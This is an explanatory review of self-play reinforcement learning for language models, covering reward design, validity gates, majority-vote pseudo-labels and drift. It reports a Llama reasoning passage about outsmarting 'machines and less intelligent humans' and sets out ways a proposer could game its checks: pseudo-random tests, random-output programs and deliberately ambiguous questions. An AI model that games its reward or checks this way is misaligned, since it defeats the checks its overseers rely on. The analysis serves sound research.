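At step 132 of the Llama run, while reasoning about what program to propose, the model set out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several instances of such reasoning with Llama, describe it as unusual and potentially concerning, and conclude that loops of this kind still need oversight.

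The prompt had asked for a program hard enough to serve as an I.Q. test, so a wish to outsmart the test-taker is close to what the model was assigned. Zhao and colleagues report no harmful program or action accompanying the passage. They print only this one and don't say how often similar ones occurred. It justifies reading a proposer's reasoning during training, but it is hardly evidence of a hostile aim.

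### Bugs in real software

An interpreter can check anything a program computes, but the only knowledge it supplies is the rules of its language. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a loop like Absolute Zero's can't acquire knowledge beyond those rules and what is already in the model. They point out that a person who learned only from a Python interpreter could master Python but would never learn what is in real codebases.

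They therefore moved the loop to existing software projects. One 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles. As proposer, it works out how to run a project's tests, breaks the code by deleting parts or undoing past changes, and then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it receives the broken project and the changes that would restore the tests, which specify what the repair must achieve. The system restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them.

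The system accepts a proposed bug only if the tests pass on the original code, enough of them fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests hide at least some of those failures. It also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the proposal because that file has nothing to do with the bug.

An invalid bug earns −1, a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs earns −0.8, and any other earns 1 − 1.8*s*. For valid bugs this is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it favours the same solve rates. But an invalid bug earns only 0.2 less than a valid one that the solver always or never repairs, while in Absolute Zero the equivalent difference is 1.

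After 150 training steps, the model's success rate had risen by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. Throughout training, it outperformed a comparison model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. Wei and colleagues put the standard error on SWE-bench Verified at around two points, so the overall gain there is well beyond noise. The model had not simply practised the test format, because the benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language and the self-play tasks never did.

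The solve rate contributed surprisingly little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the proposer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. The proposer in this variant was still trained to write valid bugs, so the comparison shows only that the learnability part of the reward added little. The wording of the instructions had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs led to trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, and to the weakest training. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better.

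Wei and colleagues also describe how a capable enough proposer could defeat the checks. If it writes the tests, it can include one that passes at random with whatever probability earns the most reward. A ban on randomness doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's repair. The same repair then always gets the same result, but whether a new repair passes is effectively random.

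A similar proposal could satisfy the Absolute Zero checks. A program could scramble its input with a long calculation and return the remainder after division by four. It would give the same output every time and the answer key would be correct, but a solver that couldn't follow the calculation and guessed evenly among the four remainders would be right about a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, that is almost exactly the solve rate that maximizes the proposer's reward. More simply, a proposer could keep to one kind of problem, such as multiplication, and add digits whenever the solver improved. Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical possibilities and don't report that their proposer adopted them. They recommend basing proposals on varied real material and stopping the proposer from moving far from its original instructions.

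### Optimization problems

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to problems such as scheduling or supply planning, where the goal is to find the cheapest or most profitable plan that meets a set of constraints. Its system, OPT-Zero, uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a problem description in ordinary language, a mathematical formulation, and code to solve it. The solver sees only the description and must write its own formulation and code. Optimization software such as Gurobi computes the best value from the proposer's formulation, and the solver's result counts as a match if it is within 1% of that value.

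The solver earns partial credit for answers that fail. Code that doesn't run gets 0.1, and a faulty formulation gets between 0.05 and 0.20, depending on which check it fails. Jiang and colleagues train with GRPO, and partial credit lets the solver learn even when all its attempts at a problem fail, as long as they fail in different ways.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward. An invalid problem earns nothing, and a valid one earns little if the proposer's own code doesn't reproduce the best value. The rest of the reward depends on the problem's structure, such as how many variables and constraints affect the solution and how closely the constraints are connected. The solve rate affects the reward only indirectly, because the target for structure is based on recent problems of medium difficulty for the solver. In their tests, this worked better than rewarding the solve rate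 itself. They report that, averaged over six benchmarks, the trained model matches leading systems developed with 10,000 to 200,000 annotated examples.

The optimization software can confirm the best value for a formulation, but it can't check whether the ordinary-language description matches that formulation. If the proposer leaves a constraint out of the description, a solver that reads it correctly may get a different value and be marked wrong. Python tasks mostly avoid this problem.

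## Running the loop without an answer key

A code interpreter cannot answer a geometry question asked in ordinary language. For such questions, R-Zero samples several answers from the solver and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label.

### One round of R-Zero

Huang and colleagues make the proposer and the solver from copies of one base model, which has learned from text but has not been trained further to follow instructions.

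Huang and colleagues train the proposer first. They prompt it to write a new competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The frozen solver answers each problem ten times, and the tent-shaped formula converts its agreement rate into the proposer's reward. After five updates, they freeze the proposer and have it write 8,000 candidate problems.

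The solver answers every candidate ten times, which makes 80,000 answers per round. A question passes the gate only if three to seven of its ten answers match the pseudo-label. Eight or more matches suggest the question is too easy. With two or fewer, the answers are so scattered that the question may be ambiguous or the pseudo-label may be wrong. The solver then trains on the remaining questions for fifteen updates. It attempts each one five more times and gets a reward of 1 for every answer that matches the pseudo-label. The next round starts with the updated solver, and the main results come from three rounds.

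Training can reinforce a wrong answer when it is the solver's most common one. The correct answer to the running-total problem is 11, but suppose five of the solver's ten answers are 26, four are 11 and one is 9. The pseudo-label is then 26, and the problem passes the gate because five answers match that label. If three of the five training attempts give 26 and two give 11, GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.82 to each wrong answer and −1.22 to each correct one, so the update makes the correct reasoning less likely.

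Without the repetition penalty, a proposer that found one question of the right difficulty could write it again and again. If near-copies of a question fill half the batch, the question earns at most 0.5, about as much as an original question with an agreement rate of 25%. An original question can therefore earn more than a repeated one even if its difficulty is further from the target. But R-Zero measures similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score that compares only wording, so the same problem with a new story may escape the penalty. The comparison also covers only one batch, so the proposer isn't penalized for repeating a question at the next update.

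### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues report two inconsistent sets of gains for the smaller Qwen model in the R-Zero paper. The abstract, which the conference version repeats, gives 6.49 points in math and 7.54 in general reasoning, but the tables of results by model give 7.36 and 4.81. The figures here are from those tables, whose averages agree with their scores on individual benchmarks.

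| Starting model | Math, 7 benchmarks | Gain | General reasoning, 3 benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 → 49.93 | +7.36 | 26.34 → 31.15 | +4.81 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 → 53.72 | +5.08 | 31.98 → 34.50 | +2.52 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 → 29.32 | +2.68 | 7.47 → 11.12 | +3.65 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 → 38.52 | +2.11 | 11.70 → 23.00 | +11.30 |

The OctoThinker models, which descend from Llama, gained less in math than the Qwen models. The largest gain in the table is OctoThinker-8B's 11.3 points in general reasoning. Most of it comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, where the model's score rose from 20.2 to 40.9. Forty-five updates on math questions are unlikely to have taught the model that much about other subjects, so it may mostly have learned to give its answers in the expected form.

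Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on all four models, and R-Zero scored between 1.0 and 3.5 points higher in math each time. R-Zero practises on math questions and Absolute Zero on programs, so the comparison suggests that practice in the tested subject can be worth more than reliable marking. They also trained the 4B model on math problems with human-checked answers. Its scores on the same seven benchmarks average 50.6, only 0.6 points above R-Zero. Training on a mixture of these problems and R-Zero's own raises the average to 51.0.

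In ablation tests on the 4B model, the full system scored 49.07 in math and 31.15 in general reasoning. Removing the gate lowered math to 47.35 and general reasoning to 26.69, almost back to the untrained model's 26.34. (The text describes the drop in general reasoning as more than six points, but the table gives 4.46.) Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to ambiguous and badly posed questions that the gate would have removed. Removing the repetition penalty hurt math more than removing the gate did, and lowered general reasoning to 28.73.

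Using two copies of the model also helps. When one model with shared weights played both roles, its math score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then declined, while the two copies reached 49.1 after the third. With Google's Gemini as the judge, 63.4% of the shared model's pseudo-labels were correct in the first round, compared with 71.0% for the two copies. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero can use one model for both roles with less risk because the interpreter computes the answers, so blind spots shared by the two roles don't affect the answers.

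### Starting from a topic

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single prompt that names a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. One model acts as both the proposer, which writes the questions, and the solver, which answers them. Chen and colleagues considered having the proposer supply answers along with its questions, but saw no reason to trust it more than a solver with the same weights.

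The choice of verifier depends on whether checking an answer is easier than finding one. In arithmetic, checking a sum is about as hard as doing it, so the verifier is a vote among four attempts. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if two or three attempts agree, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. Algebra word problems use the same scheme.

For programming, where testing a solution is usually easier than writing it, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. Chen and colleagues describe no check on the tests. If one of the five has the wrong expected output, a correct program passes only four, and the proposer earns its full reward no matter how good the solver becomes. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because it computes expected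 outputs by running the proposer's program.

Chen and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, using the coder version for programming. For arithmetic and algebra, they also ran a control in which they rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format.

| Test | Untrained | Format reward only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% ± 7.9 | 94.8% ± 0.9 |
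| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% ± 1.5 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | – | 39.1% ± 1.9 |

Learning the format accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations, but only 3.5 of the nearly 16 points gained on multiplication. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs. All the trained scores are somewhat too high, because each is the best test result in a run of 100 steps. Choosing the best step requires the test answers.

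The proposer's questions became harder during training, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at first to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by step 20. In the solution Chen and colleagues print for the second problem, the solver calculates 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, keeps only the 3, and answers 235 instead of about 235.69. They don't report the results of the other attempts, but if most of them also dropped the fraction, the vote would have rewarded the error. They acknowledge that the method cannot correct a mistake the solver makes consistently.

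### When the vote is wrong

A vote can label any question whose answers are short enough to compare, including word problems that no available program can solve. This doesn't work for essays, because no two attempts will match. Huang and colleagues therefore limit R-Zero to questions with objectively correct answers.

Within that range, the vote is useful if the solver's most likely answer is the right one. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among ten attempts, with ties broken at random, picks the right answer about 27% of the time, and a vote among 101 attempts only about 2%. In this case, extra attempts make the label more stable but also more likely to be wrong. Training then raises the wrong answer's share, which increases its majority in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*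 (2026) describes this feedback loop for existing questions and finds that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty. A proposer that looks for harder questions is therefore likely to find more questions on which the vote is wrong.

Weak majorities are a particular problem under GRPO because it reinforces each matching answer more strongly when fewer attempts match the label, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) explains. Each matching answer gets an advantage of +1.53 when 30% of attempts match, compared with +0.65 when 70% do. The paper proposes rewarding the top answer only when it has strong support and a clear lead over the next. R-Zero can't fully adopt this rule, because the rule would keep the questions on which the solver's answers already agree, and the solver has least to learn from those. Its band of three to seven matches is a compromise between reliable labels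 and useful difficulty.

Some measured error rates for majority voting are high. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, labels answers by executing code. On 7,420 groups of eight attempts, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong label 52.5% of the time. In 26.3% of the groups, at least one attempt was right but lost the vote, and in another 14.8%, all eight attempts agreed on a wrong option. R-Zero's gate would reject the unanimous groups but let through many of those in which a correct answer lost. These proportions may well be lower for math.

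In an extreme case, the majority answer stops depending on the question. When *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small Qwen model by majority vote, the model ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1. R-Zero's gate rejects unanimous questions, so it wouldn't train on such a consensus, but it would have no questions left to train on.

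*JURY-RL* (2026) still takes a majority vote, but only to nominate an answer, which a formal proof check must then confirm. When the check failed, rewarding the majority answer anyway scored 4.8 points lower than giving no reward, and also lower than ordinary majority voting without proofs. With a better fallback rule, the system came within 0.1 points of training on the true answers.

Some evidence supports voting. R-Zero's solver improved over its first three rounds although many of its labels were wrong, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that training on majority votes tracks training on verified answers. But that paper, too, says it is unsettled when training without labels works. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that models trained on their own votes can improve at first and then collapse. R-Zero follows that pattern in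 later rounds, as the section on drift describes.

### Replacing the vote with a hint

Answers to writing and advice problems can't be counted as votes, so developers usually use another model as a judge to score them. The solver may then learn to get higher scores by making its answers long or polished, and it can't improve further once the judge can't detect differences in quality between its answers. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a vote nor a judge. It has the same first author as R-Zero.

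In G-Zero, the proposer writes a request and a short hint on how to answer it well. One example in the prompt asks for a resignation email, with a hint to open with thanks for specific experiences and to keep the reason for leaving brief. The solver first answers without the hint. The system then computes how likely the solver would have been to write each token of that same answer with the hint in front of it. The proposer's reward, called Hint-δ, is the average drop:

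δ = average over tokens of [ln *P*(token | request) − ln *P*(token | request and hint)]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. A typical δ in the training data is about 0.05, so the hint makes each token roughly 5% less likely on average. δ should be small if the request is easy, because the solver's first answer already does what the hint suggests, or if the hint has no useful content. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward when the solver handles the request badly and the hint changes its approach. The system subtracts penalties for repetition and for hints longer than 200 characters.

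However, δ measures change rather than improvement. A hint to write the resignation email as a song would score well because it would make the first answer very unlikely. The prompt specifies helpful hints, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they help. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method can approach the best available solver, with an error term that grows with the number of pairs in which the hinted answer is worse. The proof doesn't establish how many such pairs there are.

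To train the solver, the system gets a second answer with the hint included. It then uses direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, to make the solver favour the hinted answer when it sees only the request. The gate keeps the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, although the proposer is rewarded more for a high δ. Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that a very large shift often means that the hint revealed the answer, or that the new answer is too far from the solver's usual writing to learn from safely. Their tests support this choice only weakly, since four versions of the gate, including one that kept every pair, averaged between 34.0 and 35.0.

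Over 70% of the first round's training pairs for Qwen3-8B-Base were requests for advice, writing and other open-ended help, and fewer than 10% were math. After two rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, while its score on the 2025 AIME math exam rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, and its AIME score barely changed. Averaged over all seven measures, Qwen gained 1.5 points and Llama gained 1.1. These effects are small and have no error bars, and only Llama showed a clear improvement in the open-ended writing that the method targets.

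### Training the judge too

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) keeps a judge but trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge is a reward model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The solver's reward is this score. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, minus a repetition penalty like R-Zero's.

The proposer's reward is highest when every answer is bad, even if the task is impossible, so it does not reward learnability. Instead, the gate selects for learnability by keeping the tasks on which the judge's scores for the solver's answers vary most, because similar scores give GRPO little training signal.

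A judge trained on its own preferences would reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues therefore build pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the system produced it. In half the pairs, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other half, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results into an answer that should beat the solver's single attempt at the whole task. The judge learns to score the expected winner higher.

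To test these expectations, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, it preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but the combined answer to the single attempt only 21.1% of the time. The judge trains on equal numbers of each kind of pair, so Opus agreed with the expected ranking in only about 55% of the first-round training pairs, little better than chance. Combined answers won more than half their comparisons from the fourth round on and later 70–80%, while the solver's win rate against the proposer fell to about 66%.

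Chu and colleagues compared the systems on Qwen3-4B-Base. The first column shows the average score on math, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second shows the average on three tests of chat and creative writing, which other language models grade.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
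| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. With a frozen judge, J-Zero matched the version with a trained judge for three rounds and then levelled off, which fits the idea that a fixed judge limits improvement. The trained judge also improved on a separate test of reward models, especially on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, with accuracy on those pairs rising from 85.1% to 89.9%.

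Even so, the frozen judge accounts for about four fifths of J-Zero's gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. That judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore covers the tasks and answers used in the loop, but not the judge's training. R-Zero and G-Zero have no comparable source of outside information, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training loop.

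The two papers also report conflicting results on how math practice affects other skills. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Huang, Liu and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered the strictest score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 43.1 to 37.6. Chu and colleagues found that it raised the same measure from 46.4 to 50.5. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference.

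J-Zero's advantage was much smaller outside the Qwen family. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 44.1 to 46.0 on checkable tasks and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones, where R-Zero reached 17.1.

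## How proposers drift toward ambiguous and noisy problems, and how to detect it

Suppose R-Zero's proposer writes this question: "A teacher divides six pupils into two teams of three. In how many ways can she do it?" The answer is 10 if the teams are interchangeable and 20 if they are distinct, such as a red team and a blue team. The wording fits both readings, so a solver that always counts correctly but picks each reading half the time will answer 10 in about half of its attempts and 20 in the rest.

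R-Zero's tent-shaped reward depends only on how many of the solver's ten answers match the most common one. A five–five split earns 1, six–four earns 0.8 and seven–three earns 0.6. The ambiguous question about teams, which the solver reads each way half the time, earns 0.75 on average. About 89% of the time it also passes the gate, which admits questions with three to seven matches. A clearly worded problem that the solver gets right half the time has about the same average reward and the same chance of passing, because its answers split in the same way. The solver could improve with practice on the clear problem, but on the ambiguous one it already counts the teams correctly under either reading.

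A third reading makes the question more profitable still. If the solver never miscounts and all readings are equally likely, the averages are:

| Readings | Average reward | Chance of passing the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.80 | over 99% |

When a problem has three readings, the most common answer usually gets four or five of the ten votes, close to the target of one half. With two readings, it gets at least five and often six or seven. A clear problem can get as high a reward as one with three readings only if the solver's mistakes concentrate on a few wrong answers.

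Ambiguous questions can still earn the highest reward when there is an answer key. If the key gives 20, the solver is right half the time, which maximizes any reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate. If the majority vote sets the answer instead, and six of ten answers are 10, training makes 10 more likely. After a few such questions, the solver may adopt the convention that teams are interchangeable. Its answers then agree more often, which looks like learning, and the proposer has to find a new ambiguity to earn its reward.

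In code, the equivalent is a program that picks one of four words at random and prints it. The solver can only guess, so it matches the recorded output a quarter of the time. Under Absolute Zero's reward with eight attempts, the program would earn 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest possible average. The validity checks remove this incentive. Even if the program got around the ban on the *random* module, its outputs would agree across two runs only a quarter of the time. A failed check gives the proposer a reward of −1, so the average would drop to about −0.59.

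### The noisy television

Research on artificial curiosity met the same problem decades earlier. Curious agents receive an intrinsic reward, which comes from their own learning rather than from a task. In the first systems, from 1990, the reward was proportional to the error of a model that predicted what the agent would observe next. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls the optimistic assumption behind this design, that the model would improve wherever its error was high. In 1991 he pointed out that such an agent will concentrate on places where noise or the model's own limits keep the error high. He proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in the model instead. The agent then gets no reward for watching a dark room, which the model can already predict, or a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to predict.

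*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) defines the curiosity reward as the surprisal of an event, −ln *P*(event), where *P* is the probability that the agent's model gave the event. If the event is random, even a perfect model's average surprisal equals the event's entropy. The program with four random words would therefore give a curious agent a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, every time it ran, however long the agent trained.

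Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, and this problem didn't arise in the games. They then used a maze of nine rooms in which agents also got a reward for reaching the last room. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

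One remedy is to measure prediction error only on the parts of a scene that the agent can affect, which excludes a television that flickers by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then produce the noise. A proposer always has this kind of control, because it writes the problems. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that is the source of the randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

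A learnability reward gives some protection against noise that a reward for prediction error does not. A program that prints a random ten-digit number would keep rewarding an agent for prediction error, but it earns a proposer nothing because the solver never guesses the number. The proposer is rewarded only for noise with a few likely outcomes, such as a program that prints one of four words at random or a question with two readings.

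Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a model or missing information can have exactly the same effect as true randomness. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which a short program can compute but a simple statistical learner can predict no better than by guessing. A problem that asks for a distant digit of π would be noise to a solver that can't do the calculation, even though the answer is fixed.

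### R-Zero's labels over four rounds

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, describes the solver's training as effectively unsupervised in mathematics without an answer key. To measure the effect on R-Zero's pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds, applied the gate's filter, and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%.

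They also used Gemini as the judge over four rounds, both for the standard system and for the version with one shared model. These are the results for the 4B model:

| Round | Math score, two copies | Correct labels | Math score, shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

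The standard system kept improving while its labels got worse, then lost 2.6 points in the fourth round but stayed above the untrained model's score of 42.6. By the third round, only a third of the shared model's labels were correct.

The results for other model sizes suggest that wrong labels don't explain the decline in performance well. The smallest model (0.6B parameters) peaked after one round, while the 4B model peaked after three. Their labels were about equally accurate, at 70.6% and 71.0% in the first round and 44.0% and 42.2% in the fourth. The smaller model therefore began to decline when about 70% of its labels were correct, while the larger one kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues find no level of label accuracy that triggers the collapse. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose variety or amplify its own biases.

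The falling label accuracy is also hard to interpret, because difficult but valid problems lower it too. Huang and colleagues tested the first-round solver on questions from all three rounds to show that difficulty was rising. It agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first round's questions, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. The untrained model, however, did better on the second round's questions (52.5%) than on the first's (48.0%). Ambiguous questions would also lower the solver's agreement with GPT-4o, since the two would sometimes choose different readings.

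When a question has two equally likely readings, the vote matches the judge's answer about half the time. If every other label were correct, roughly 42% of the questions would have to be ambiguous in this way to give an accuracy of 79%, and roughly 74% to give 63%. Even if every question had two readings, accuracy would be about 50%, so Gemini's estimate of 42.2% in the fourth round must have some other cause, such as hard problems, questions with more than two readings or no answer, or mistakes by Gemini. The two judges' estimates for the third round differ by 14 points, though on different samples, so the downward trend is more certain than the exact accuracy figures.

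### Taking the gate away

Pu and colleagues avoided uncertain labels by using problems whose answers a program can compute. Their solver predicts the output of Python programs, as in the running-total problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, and varied the gate and both rewards.

The gate either applies the two-run check or admits every proposal the system can parse. The solver's reward is either *grounded* (1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise) or *intrinsic* (the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer). The proposer's reward is the solver's failure rate, which is grounded if the interpreter supplies the answer key and intrinsic if the key is the output the proposer claimed.

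They ran seven of the eight combinations on Python and on a twin task that they designed to rule out other explanations. The twin uses a small invented language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression evaluates to a single integer, so no output can be ambiguous. The model also has no earlier experience of the language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Twin task |
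|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model* | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67% | 63% |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the solver learned to predict Python outputs well even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. When the gate was off, accuracy ended near zero in every Python run, far below that of the untrained model. Accuracy also collapsed on two other kinds of programming problem, predicting inputs and writing code.

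The runs collapsed in two ways. When the solver's reward was intrinsic, the solver learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. Pu and colleagues measure this as the average agreement reward minus the true accuracy. In the running-total problem, the eight answers split into groups of three, four and one. Each attempt's reward is its group's share of the eight, so the average is 0.41. The true accuracy is 0.38, so the gap is 0.03. If training leads all eight attempts to the wrong answer, 26, the reward rises to 1, the accuracy falls to 0 and the gap is 1. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, so nothing moves the solver away from the wrong answer. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

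A grounded solver can't earn reward by agreeing on a wrong answer, but it collapsed on Python too. Without the gate, the training pool filled with programs whose output was not well defined. For example, Python gives text a new hash value in each run, so a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order every time. Other programs depended on side effects or on how the computer displays decimal numbers. The interpreter's output was then one of several possible answers, and matching it was weak evidence that the solver had understood the program.

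The twin task supports this explanation. Its language can't produce such programs, and without a gate, its grounded solvers stayed close to the untrained model's 53%. The intrinsic solvers still collapsed, which suggests that a solver can drift into empty agreement without ambiguous output.

More surprisingly, an intrinsic solver collapsed sooner on Python when the proposer was grounded, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think a proposer with access to the true answers writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer, right or wrong. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the grounded proposer affected only the speed of the collapse. On the twin task, however, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher, at 38% against 18%. The paradox may therefore not hold beyond Python, and it could also be chance, since there is only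 one unreplicated figure per combination.

### A gate that leaks

Real gates make errors, so Pu and colleagues also tested letting through a fixed share of the rejected programs, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. The gap between agreement and accuracy rose from 0.16 with no leak to 0.44 when 5% of the rejected programs got through, but accuracy on Python test problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

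A developer who watched only the average over a wider mix of tests would have missed this collapse. At a leak of 40%, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that value only at a leak of 70%.

The leak rate is the chance that a bad program is admitted, and the share of bad programs in the pool can be much higher. If half of all proposals are bad, a 5% leak rate makes about one admitted program in 21 bad. If 95% are bad, nearly half of the admitted programs are bad. This may partly explain why self-play seems so sensitive to noise. Pu and colleagues cite work on fixed problem sets in which training with a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time recovered most of the performance achieved with a clean one. They themselves attribute the sensitivity of self-play to bad problems also changing what the proposer writes next, which adds more noise.

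They also waited until the solver had stabilised, introducing the 5% leak after 150 steps with a strict gate. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% without the leak. Yet accuracy stayed near 67% in the run that had the same leak from the start. A later leak should not do more harm than one that was always there, so results probably vary a good deal between runs. The collapse at 40% is much too large for such variation to explain, but the exact thresholds are less reliable.

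### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate keeps self-play stable whatever the reward, and that no reward they tested does so without one. The Python results fit this, but the range of rewards tested was narrow. They define the proposer's reward as the solver's failure rate, even for problems the solver never gets right, so the reward is highest for completely unpredictable programs. Absolute Zero's reward gives nothing for those programs, but it would still reward a program with four random outputs. A reward that penalised differing outputs would discourage some of the problems that the gate removes, but none of the seven combinations includes one.

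Results on the twin task also weaken the claim. With the gate off and a grounded solver, one run reached 58%, close to the 60% to 63% of the gated runs. Each figure comes from 150 problems and has a margin of error of about eight points, too wide to distinguish these runs. When a problem can't have more than one answer, true marks may do nearly as well without a gate. Pu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the interpreter an implicit gate.

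Other experiments suggest that the exact shape of the proposer's reward matters little once its proposals are checked. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) put R-Zero's tent-shaped reward into Absolute Zero's loop, where an interpreter checks proposals. Final accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward, and the solver's entropy hardly changed. But even with checking, a badly chosen reward can make the proposer fail. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains agents to answer questions by searching, and the questions must pass a verification step. With a punitive reward, the proposer stopped producing valid questions. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because the solver was overfitting to an existing pool of questions.

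Training with a strict gate can run short of new problems even when the reward is sound. When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate and intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool late in training. With grounded rewards, learning was fast for the first 160 steps, slowed while the solver reused old problems, and stopped after about 440 steps. Loosening the gate didn't help, and Pu and colleagues recommend adding problems from outside instead.

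R-Zero collapsed even though it has a gate. The gate selects questions by agreement, the same quantity that the proposer's reward depends on, so a question that earns a high reward for being ambiguous will usually pass. Pu and colleagues' gate tests a separate property, whether the program has a stable output. Their results, from one small model and two output-prediction tasks, support adding an independent validity test before fine-tuning the reward. They don't show how to build such a test for word problems, where no program can check whether a question has a single answer.

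### How to check for drift

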